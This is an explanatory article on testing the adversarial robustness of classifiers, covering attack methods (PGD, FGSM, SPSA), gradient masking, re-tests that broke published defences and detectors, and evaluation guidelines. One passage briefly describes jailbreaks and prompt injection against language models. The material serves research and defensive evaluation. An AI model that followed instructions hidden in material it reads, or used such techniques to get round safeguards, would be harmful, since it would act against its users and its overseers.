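# Testing adversarial robustness with diverse and adaptive attacks: AutoAttack, the guidance of Carlini and colleagues, and language-model jailbreaks

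## What an adversarial-robustness evaluation measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. An *adversarial example* is an input altered in this way, usually too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely perceptible changes to a handful of photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled them all "ostrich". A *defence* is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to withstand such attacks. Evaluating a defence means estimating how often the model still gives right answers when the attacker uses the most effective attack available.

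The stock illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look identical, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one "gibbon". (The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the pair.)

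Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect on classification. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε, while random changes mostly cancel out.

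### The threat model

The claim that a model is robust can be tested only if it specifies the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks the designers of a defence to state a *threat model*, meaning the goals, capabilities and knowledge of the attacker they claim to withstand. Without one, either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one would. For example, an attacker allowed to replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon would always succeed.

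An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants a detector to pass it as harmless and gains nothing if the detector flags harmless software.

For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined as a permitted range around each input. The most common choice is an L-infinity bound, which limits how much any single value can change but not how many values change. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A bound of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. This is the usual bound for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32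 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Even counting only whole levels, the range around one picture can contain 17 to the power of 3,072 different pictures, a number with 3,780 digits.

Real attackers do not observe such limits, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is "highly limited". They defend it because it allows exact, checkable claims, and because a model that fails within so narrow a range will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. An adversarial example from outside the stated range may be a useful discovery, but it does not refute a claim of robustness within that range.

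Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has full access to the model's internals, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs. This can make a very large difference to the measured accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and then tested it on two sets of adversarial examples made with the same algorithm. The defended network correctly classified 86.0% of the pictures when the examples were built on an ordinarily trained version of the network, but only 50.0% when they were built on the defended network itself.

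A robustness evaluation should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and is long established in security research. It applies even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. Designers may keep a small secret, as cryptographers keep a key, but Carlini and colleagues attach two conditions to it. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness for every input meets both conditions. A single fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

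### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly after every permitted attack. In symbols:

robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of [ minimum over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of correct(x′, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its true label, ε is the bound (8/255, say), and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The term correct(x′, y) equals 1 if the model gives x′ the label y, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the minimum over every x′ within the bound, a single misclassified x′ reduces an input's score from 1 to 0. These scores are then averaged over inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, write the same quantity as the probability that the model is both correct on an input and stable throughout the range around it.

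A minimum is harder to estimate by sampling than an average. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker looks for it deliberately. A tester also can't try everything in a range as large as the one worked out above. Brau and colleagues note that settling the question exactly by proof is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Testers therefore use attacks, which are methods of searching for failures.

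The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

The image after t steps is xₜ. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets further from the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose, and the sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. The step size is α. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. The search usually starts from a random point inside the range. For a bound of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels.

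The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to make a classifier label the panda a gibbon, is PGD with a single step of the largest permitted size: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). For a linear model with two classes, this step reaches the exact worst case because the slope is the same everywhere. In a deep network the slope changes along the way, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. FGSM is the weakest member of the family, and its inventors never meant it as a serious test. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it "was designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal".

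### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a permitted x′ that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust at the original input. Anyone can confirm this by checking that x′ lies within the permitted range and running the model on it once. If the attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and a tester cannot determine which from the failed attack alone.

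The same point follows from the formula. The definition takes a minimum over the whole range, while a test takes it over only the few points that the attacks reached, and a minimum over fewer points can never be lower. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at or above the true figure for the same test inputs. If an input counts as lost when any attack succeeds on it, adding another attack can only lower the measurement or leave it unchanged. The error from a weak attack always makes the defence look more robust than it is, whereas the sampling error in an ordinary test on 10,000 pictures may put accuracy half a point too high or too low, with no bias in either direction.

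Results from Mądry and colleagues show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. With a bound of 8 levels, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. Only the search had improved, so a reader who saw just the FGSM result would have overrated the network by at least ten points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later tested a CIFAR-10 model from the same work with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks. They measured a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%.

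In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested a defence that cleans up images before classifying them. Its accuracy was 75% under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one. They call the gap between a model's true and measured vulnerability its *obscurity* to an attack. On their account, a high score can mean either that the model has few adversarial examples or that it has many that the attack cannot find. *Gradient masking*, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, is one cause of the second.

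### Certified lower bounds

A proof can give a lower bound on the true figure. A *certificate* proves that no change to a particular input within a given range alters the model's label. Brau and colleagues describe a way to get one that takes only a single run of the network. Designers build the network so that no output score can move by more than L times the largest change to any input value (L is the network's *Lipschitz constant*). Within a range of ε, each score then moves by at most L × ε, so the top score's lead over the runner-up shrinks by at most 2 × L × ε. If the lead is bigger than that, the label cannot change.

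A certificate proves that a label is stable and says nothing about whether it is right, since a confidently wrong model can be stably wrong. *Certified robust accuracy* therefore counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate for the full range. It is a lower bound because a missing certificate, like a failed attack, may reflect the weakness of the method. True robust accuracy on the test inputs lies between the two:

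certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

Papers use the term "empirical robust accuracy" for different quantities. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), it means the score under attack, which is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses it for the certified share, which is a lower bound.

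*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds for two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. For the network trained to be verifiable, a verifier certified 35.84% of the test pictures and 36.69% survived AutoAttack, so the true value is known to within one percentage point. The other network, trained only to resist attacks, did better under AutoAttack, at 41.99%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds. The true value for that network could therefore be almost anywhere below 41.99%. It is probably not far below, given how hard AutoAttack searches, but this is unproven. The verifiable network was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, classifying 53.69% correctly, against 73.55% for the other.

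The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for this setting is 40.39%. Accuracy measured under attack is much higher. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed at this bound on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%, and the best model reached 75.28%. The evidence for the strongest image defences therefore comes almost entirely from failed attacks, and its value depends on how strong those attacks were.

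### Language models, and two ways to strengthen a test

With language models, the attacker writes text instead of making small changes to pixels. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that make it act against its user's interests. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whereas a measured success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve with the same goals. This lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine, so a *judge*, either a person or another model, has to decide whether each answer counts.

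For both images and text, a tester can tighten the bound by making the attacks more diverse or by making them adaptive. Attacks are *diverse* when they search in different ways. For example, one might follow gradients while another only compares outputs. Running several similar attacks adds little. Carlini and colleagues point out that PGD and the older Basic Iterative Method, for instance, are nearly identical apart from the random start. An attack is *adaptive* when someone has designed or adjusted it with knowledge of the defence it faces, which is how *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses the word.

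Suppose a defence smooths every image before passing it to a network. If an evaluator runs four very different attacks on the network alone and then passes the resulting images through the smoothing, the test is diverse but not adaptive. A single run of PGD that computes its gradients through the smoothing step is adaptive, but it is only one attack. Kerckhoffs' principle matters to the choice between these tests because a real attacker would know about the smoothing. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient, and consider a test that stops there "of very limited utility".

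## Why a defence can withstand one attack and still be weak

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an adversarial example only if the gradient gives a useful search direction, the loss rises as the model gets closer to a mistake, and the search runs for long enough. A defence that breaks any of these conditions will survive the attack, even if it removes no adversarial examples. Training on the attack can also help a model survive it. Researchers learned most of this in 2017 and 2018 by re-testing published defences. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that few defences had withstood adaptive attacks, and that other researchers had quickly refuted most papers that proposed defences.

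### Broken, random and vanishing gradients

The term *gradient masking* comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also demonstrated a way around it. The attacker uses a substitute model with usable gradients to build adversarial examples, then gives them to the defended model. In one test the defended model misclassified up to 71.25% of them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients. The first is to include an operation with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten digits 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged but occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The designers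 wrote a special attack for these inputs, trained a network on it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of about 8 levels. Yet adversarial examples built on a different network reduced the accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access could have used those examples too, so the white-box search must have been missing them. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation for the encoding when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%.

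Randomness can also help a weak defence withstand an attack. One defence resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Its designers attacked a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, measured 32.8% accuracy, and said that attacking the full range of patterns was computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradient over many random draws reduced accuracy to zero.

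Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very long computation, because the chain rule multiplies one factor per step and the product can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move a picture back towards the training data, has this problem. Its accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9% when Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient instead of computing it through every step.

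These gradient problems can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks that classify marks on ballots. The networks were often so confident that the limited precision of computer arithmetic rounded their outputs to exactly 1 and 0. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a newer case, in which defences that clean up images with diffusion models gave attackers incorrect gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests a defence that compresses images. Replacing the defence's gradient with random noise produced about the same results, which suggests that the real gradient gave the attack very little useful information.

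### A loss that does not track success

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ran into this problem with a detector that classifies each picture 30 times, switching off different neurons at random each time, and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. They first merged the classifier and the detector into one function and searched for inputs that fooled both. This had worked against other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the inputs they produced. The detector's score was built from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single setting could balance fooling the system against keeping the change to the picture small.

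They then made several fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and searched for a picture that every copy would give the same wrong label, leaving no variation to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Their first attempt had also been white-box and adaptive, but if they had stopped there, the detector would have looked fairly strong.

### Too few steps and starting points

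*Adversarial logit pairing* trains a network to give similar raw scores to a picture and its adversarial version. Its designers reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attack on ImageNet photographs at a bound of 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the designers' own test code with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, which cut accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, they reduced it to 0.6%. The designers accepted the result but replied that their 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the two figures describe different networks.

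*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) gives a cleaner comparison. Mosbach and colleagues tested logit squeezing, a related defence that needs less computation, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 70.6% under PGD with 40 small steps, 39.0% with 200 larger ones, and 5.0% when they kept the most damaging of 10,000 random starting points for each picture. Under the same three attacks, a network trained on PGD examples scored 95.2%, 92.7% and 88.0%. The squeezed network's loss surface has many local peaks, and a search that climbs the nearest one gets stuck. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing still scored 88.9% on MNIST under their strongest attack, and Mosbach and colleagues did not dismiss all logit pairing methods.

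### Training on the attack used for testing

*Adversarial training* generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and teaches it their correct labels. If the attack used to generate them takes only one step, the model can do well either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface near each image so that the step goes in a poor direction.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that training an ImageNet classifier on one-step attacks had weakened the attack more than it had made the classifier resistant. The classifier misclassified 22.0% of unaltered pictures and 26.6% under the one-step attack, so it looked very robust. But its error rose to 36.3% on examples built on another network, and to 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before following the gradient. Examples built on the trained classifier were also less effective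 against other models. An undefended network misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those built on an ordinary version of the classifier.

This can happen suddenly partway through one-step training, when accuracy under PGD collapses to 0% on the training data. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this *catastrophic overfitting*. In the runs that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, the collapse came at about the thirteenth pass through the data. Accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same moment, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen an improvement.

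Training with several steps makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied a popular multi-step method on CIFAR-100. Two runs differed only in their random seed. The first scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, and the second scored 28.7% and 10.4%. Choosing the run with the higher PGD score would have meant choosing the one that was about half as robust under AutoAttack. Seven of ten runs at that setting showed signs of masking, but none of ten did when the number of images per training step was doubled.

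### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, from the first seven papers on the subject. They rebuilt seven of the methods because the designers had not released their code. They tried three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew the method but not the trained detector or its exact training data.

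Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than believed even against the unaware attacker, because the attack was stronger than the ones their designers had used. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. It caught 81% of those from the stronger attack, and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

An attacker with full knowledge beat all ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner measured how much more the attacker had to change an image once each detector was in place. Five detectors made no difference, three made a slight one, and two helped only on simple data. The detector that switches off neurons did best, requiring a change about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only detector not completely broken.

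One detector failed for a reason unrelated to gradients. It caught ordinary attacks on MNIST because they slightly change the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in the original digits. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the detector could not distinguish adversarial images from original ones.

### The defences accepted at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model that each paper had stated. Designers' figures and results under the new attacks compare as follows:

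| Defence | Data | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
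| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The remaining three defences also masked their gradients. Accuracy fell to 5% for a method that detects adversarial examples by their distance from neighbouring inputs, and to 0% for stochastic activation pruning, which drops neurons at random. The attack only partly broke Defense-GAN, which redraws each digit with a generative model, succeeding on 45% of MNIST digits.

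*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrects the 2018 result for that defence. The paper, by one of the defence's designers and one of its attackers, reports that the 2018 study rebuilt the defence without a step that averages the output over many runs. The 2018 attack failed against the correct version, which kept its claimed accuracy. A repaired attack, which took its gradients from the network without the pruning, then reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The count of seven therefore stands, but for two years it included a result based on an attack against an incorrect version of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both teams had published their code.

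### Why adversarial training with PGD held up

Mądry and colleagues trained their network to solve a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for an x′ with high loss for each picture, and training then adjusts θ to lower the loss at that x′. If PGD nearly reaches the true maximum, a low training loss means that few adversarial examples remain. Otherwise, training can lower the loss by making high-loss inputs harder for the attack to find without removing them, as happened with one-step training.

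Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the highest possible loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses were nearly equal, with none far above the rest, so one run was about as good as many. A random start and several steps also make PGD harder to defeat by distorting the loss surface only near the original picture. Adversarial training with PGD adds nothing to the finished network that would block gradients, so a tester can attack the network directly.

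The best outside evidence comes from Uesato and colleagues, who attacked a network of this kind with SPSA, a method that doesn't use gradients. SPSA estimates the slope by comparing the model's outputs at pairs of nearby points, so masked gradients should not stop it. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and only 0.2% of pictures withstood PGD but not SPSA. On PixelDefend, by contrast, SPSA reduced accuracy from 75% to 10%.

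None of this is a proof. Mądry and colleagues only conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and the later results on CIFAR-100 show that multi-step training can go wrong too. The method also needs a large enough network, since small networks trained this way learned to give every picture the same label. But it compares well with more elaborate alternatives. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, less than adversarial training achieved alone, because its designers had trained it against a weaker attack.

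### Whether the studies chose weak defences

Easy targets may partly explain why these researchers broke so many defences. Carlini and Wagner tested the earliest papers in a new field, and one of their ten methods just blurs the image, which its own designers called "overly simplistic". Uesato and colleagues chose defences that they already suspected of hiding adversarial examples, plus adversarial training, which they did not suspect, so their success rate is weak evidence about defences in general. But they also looked for strong examples of each type, including the two top entries in a 2017 competition. The winner was the image-cleaning defence that fell from 75% to 0% in their tests. It had performed well in the competition against more than 100 attacks that did not know which defence they faced, but it could not withstand PGD run through the whole system.

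The ICLR study is much harder to dismiss, because Athalye and colleagues examined every accepted paper that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defences that offered proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. The nine they examined had all passed peer review. They failed to refute two of the nine, so their methods did not break every defence.

Peer review may have made the proportion worse. Reviewers favour high scores, and a defence can score high because it is robust or because its test is weak. When real robustness is rare, many of the accepted papers will owe their scores to weak tests. Seven in nine is therefore better evidence about impressive published results of that period than about all the defences people had tried.

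The problem continued after the early papers, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same mistake in a related field, where defences are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers in that field had built defences that change the gradients but kept testing them with fixed attacks at fixed settings.

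## Planning the evaluation and checking that the attacks work

By 2019, many published defences had failed because of the same few mistakes. Carlini and colleagues used that experience to write guidelines, which contain a checklist of common errors and advice on planning an evaluation. They included every item because they knew of several broken defences whose flaw it would have revealed.

### From claim to release

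A defence's designers first state their claim and its threat model. They might claim that a network keeps at least 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the whole defence and may change each colour value by up to 8 levels. An attack that stays within those limits and reduces accuracy to 45% would refute the claim.

The designers then attack the whole defence, including any part that cleans the picture, adds noise or rejects suspicious inputs, and the attacker's loss has to account for those parts. If the defence rejects inputs, the designers should also report how many ordinary inputs it rejects at each setting, because a detector could catch every attack simply by flagging every input.

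The next step is for the designers to try to break their own defence. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool", which is relevant to designers who have spent months on a defence and then see an attack on it fail. Carlini and colleagues want them to ask why the attack failed and what kind of attack might work. Running well-known attacks at their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against older defences. The designers also should not rely on the attack they used in training.

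Finally, the designers release their code and the exact trained model they tested, ideally with a one-line script that runs the full defence on an input. This saves other people a lot of work. The team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Releasing the exact model also prevents disputes like the one over adversarial logit pairing, where the two sides had measured different models.

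### Secrets and the unaware attacker

A defence may keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it. Few parts of a defence meet both conditions. A defence that draws fresh random numbers may hide the numbers but not the distribution they come from. The presence of a detector and the method used to train the network both fail the first condition, because replacing either would mean building a new defence.

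Some evaluations assume an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this, since withstanding such an attacker is the least any defence should manage. Carlini and Wagner included this kind of attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors only to show that some detectors failed even then. Carlini and colleagues write in the guidelines that the two regret not making this explicit, and ask other researchers to stop citing the study in support of such tests.

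### The sanity tests

Most of the sanity tests compare two attacks, one of which could do everything the other does and more. If the attack with more options does worse, its search must have missed inputs that would have succeeded, whatever the defence is.

Iterated attacks should beat single-step ones, because an iterated attack could always stop after its first step. When PGD (iterated) does worse than FGSM (single-step), the step size may be too large, or the gradient may point in an unhelpful direction. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single input to see whether the attack is making progress.

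An attack's success rate should also rise as the permitted change grows, since a larger range contains the smaller one, and it should eventually reach 100%. If an attacker may change every pixel value by half the full scale, any image can be turned into the same plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess. An attack that still fails at this bound is missing adversarial examples that certainly exist. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such a failure, in which an iterated attack left one ballot-reading network with 16% accuracy even though the bound was the entire range of pixel values.

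A third test compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that do not. An attacker with full access can ignore the gradients, so having them should never hurt. If a gradient-free attack does better, the defence is probably masking its gradients. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that a gradient attack with the usual loss left 89.48% accuracy, while a gradient-free attack left 35.82%. A gradient attack with a different loss reduced accuracy to zero, so the fault lay in the first attack's loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses the same test on a range of classifiers that work by measuring similarity to training examples. It compares PGD with the gradient-free method SPSA and finds signs of masking in only one type of classifier.

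Evaluators should make this comparison image by image as well as on average, because a gradient attack can succeed more often overall and still fail on many images that the gradient-free attack breaks. The comparison is least useful for defences that behave randomly, which tend to defeat existing gradient-free attacks too. Some defences hide or round off the model's confidence scores, which most gradient-free attacks need. Attacks that use only the final label avoid this problem but take many more queries.

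Lastly, doubling the number of attack steps should not change the model's measured accuracy. If accuracy falls, the original attack had not converged, a problem that made adversarial logit pairing look robust. At a bound of 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues cite one case that needed a million. They also note that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Passing this test shows only that the attack has stopped improving, possibly at a poor solution.

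The checklist has several similar checks that take less work. Random noise should find fewer adversarial examples than a proper attack, even with 10,000 or more tries per picture. An attack on a randomised defence should succeed once the tester fixes the random numbers at one value. It should also succeed on a similar model without the defence, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably broken.

### A worked example

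Suppose a paper reports these results for a new CIFAR-10 defence (the numbers are invented):

| Attack | Bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% |
| FGSM, 1 step | 8/255 | 71% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 55% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 128/255 | 41% |
| SPSA, gradient-free | 8/255 | 37% |

The paper's main figure is 62%. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, doubling PGD's steps doesn't change the result, and accuracy falls as the perturbation bound grows. These results might satisfy a hurried reader.

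The row for 128/255 shows that the attack is failing. Changing each pixel by up to 128 levels is enough to turn every picture into the same grey square. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which is right for only a tenth of the pictures if the ten classes are equally common. True robust accuracy at this bound is therefore at most 10%, and PGD has missed adversarial examples for at least 31% of the test set.

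We can't tell from that row how robust the network is at 8/255, but the last row helps. SPSA did far better than PGD despite having less information, which is the usual sign of masked gradients. PGD's result stays at 62% because the attack reliably gets stuck. The headline figure is at least 25 points too high.

The 37% accuracy under SPSA is still an upper bound. PGD broke 27% of the pictures and SPSA broke 52%. If PGD's 27% includes 5 percentage points that SPSA missed, counting a picture as broken when either attack succeeds lowers accuracy to 32%. This is why the guidelines call for the worst result on each input as well as the average for each attack.

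Real papers have contained tables as odd as this one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, an input-filtering defence by Diallo and Patras that a leading security conference had accepted. The published results included about 93% accuracy at a perturbation bound of half the full scale. PGD with 100 steps was a less effective attack than FGSM. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD.

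The cause was a single line in the evaluation code that replaced the filter's usable gradient with a crude approximation. With that line corrected and enough attack steps, accuracy fell to 0% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The designers released three more versions, and for each, Carlini found a one-line change that refuted its claims. On the last version, ordinary PGD *raised* accuracy to 100%, and reversing the direction of its steps cut accuracy to 4%.

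Diallo and Patras replied that the expectation about large bounds was theoretically sound, but that no particular attack was guaranteed to find the adversarial examples. That is true, and the test is meant to show when an attack has failed to find them. They also said that gradient-free attacks lay outside their threat model, which covered only attackers who use gradients. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also choose not to use it.

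### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Sanity tests can reveal a fault only if it shows in the results. Two later papers, both co-authored by Carlini, examine the attack more directly.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. A reader may reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without proving the opposite. They argue that a reader should likewise be able to reject an evaluation by showing that its attack is too weak to support the claim, even if nobody has broken the defence yet.

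Their *binarization test* builds a version of the defence that is certain to have an adversarial example, then checks whether the attack finds it. For each test picture, it works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random points well inside the permitted range and one at its very edge, where every value has changed by the maximum amount.
2. Run all of them, along with the original picture, through the defended network up to its second-to-last layer.
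3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes, trained to put the edge point in one class and everything else in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network.

The edge point is now an adversarial example by construction, and most of the defence is still in place. The attack's score is the share of pictures for which it finds that point or any other point that changes the label.

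The test's difficulty must be set carefully, because almost any attack will pass a test that is too easy, and even a good attack can fail one that is very hard. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. The tester then runs a purely random search on the same networks. If the random search does about as well, the attack's high score is little evidence that it works.

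They tried the test on thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and a pass mark of 0.95. The original attacks on eleven of the defences failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, but not the other two. On one of those two, the attack scored 0.04 because a bug let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

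The other was a detector. The test for a detector has two forms, one with a planted example that the detector accepts and one with a planted example that it flags. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of them. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two forms. An attack written to fool both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

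Two faulty evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, the attack was sound, but the designers had set it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected its prediction. The test cannot detect this mistake because the modified network starts with every picture classified correctly. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to show anything.

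All thirteen defences were breakable, so the experiment is better evidence of how often the test catches a bad evaluation than of how often it would reject a good one. For four of the defences, even the improved attack that broke them scored below the pass mark. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that still better attacks exist for at least some of the four. The test also needs changes for networks whose last layer works differently, and it may not be possible for some designs.

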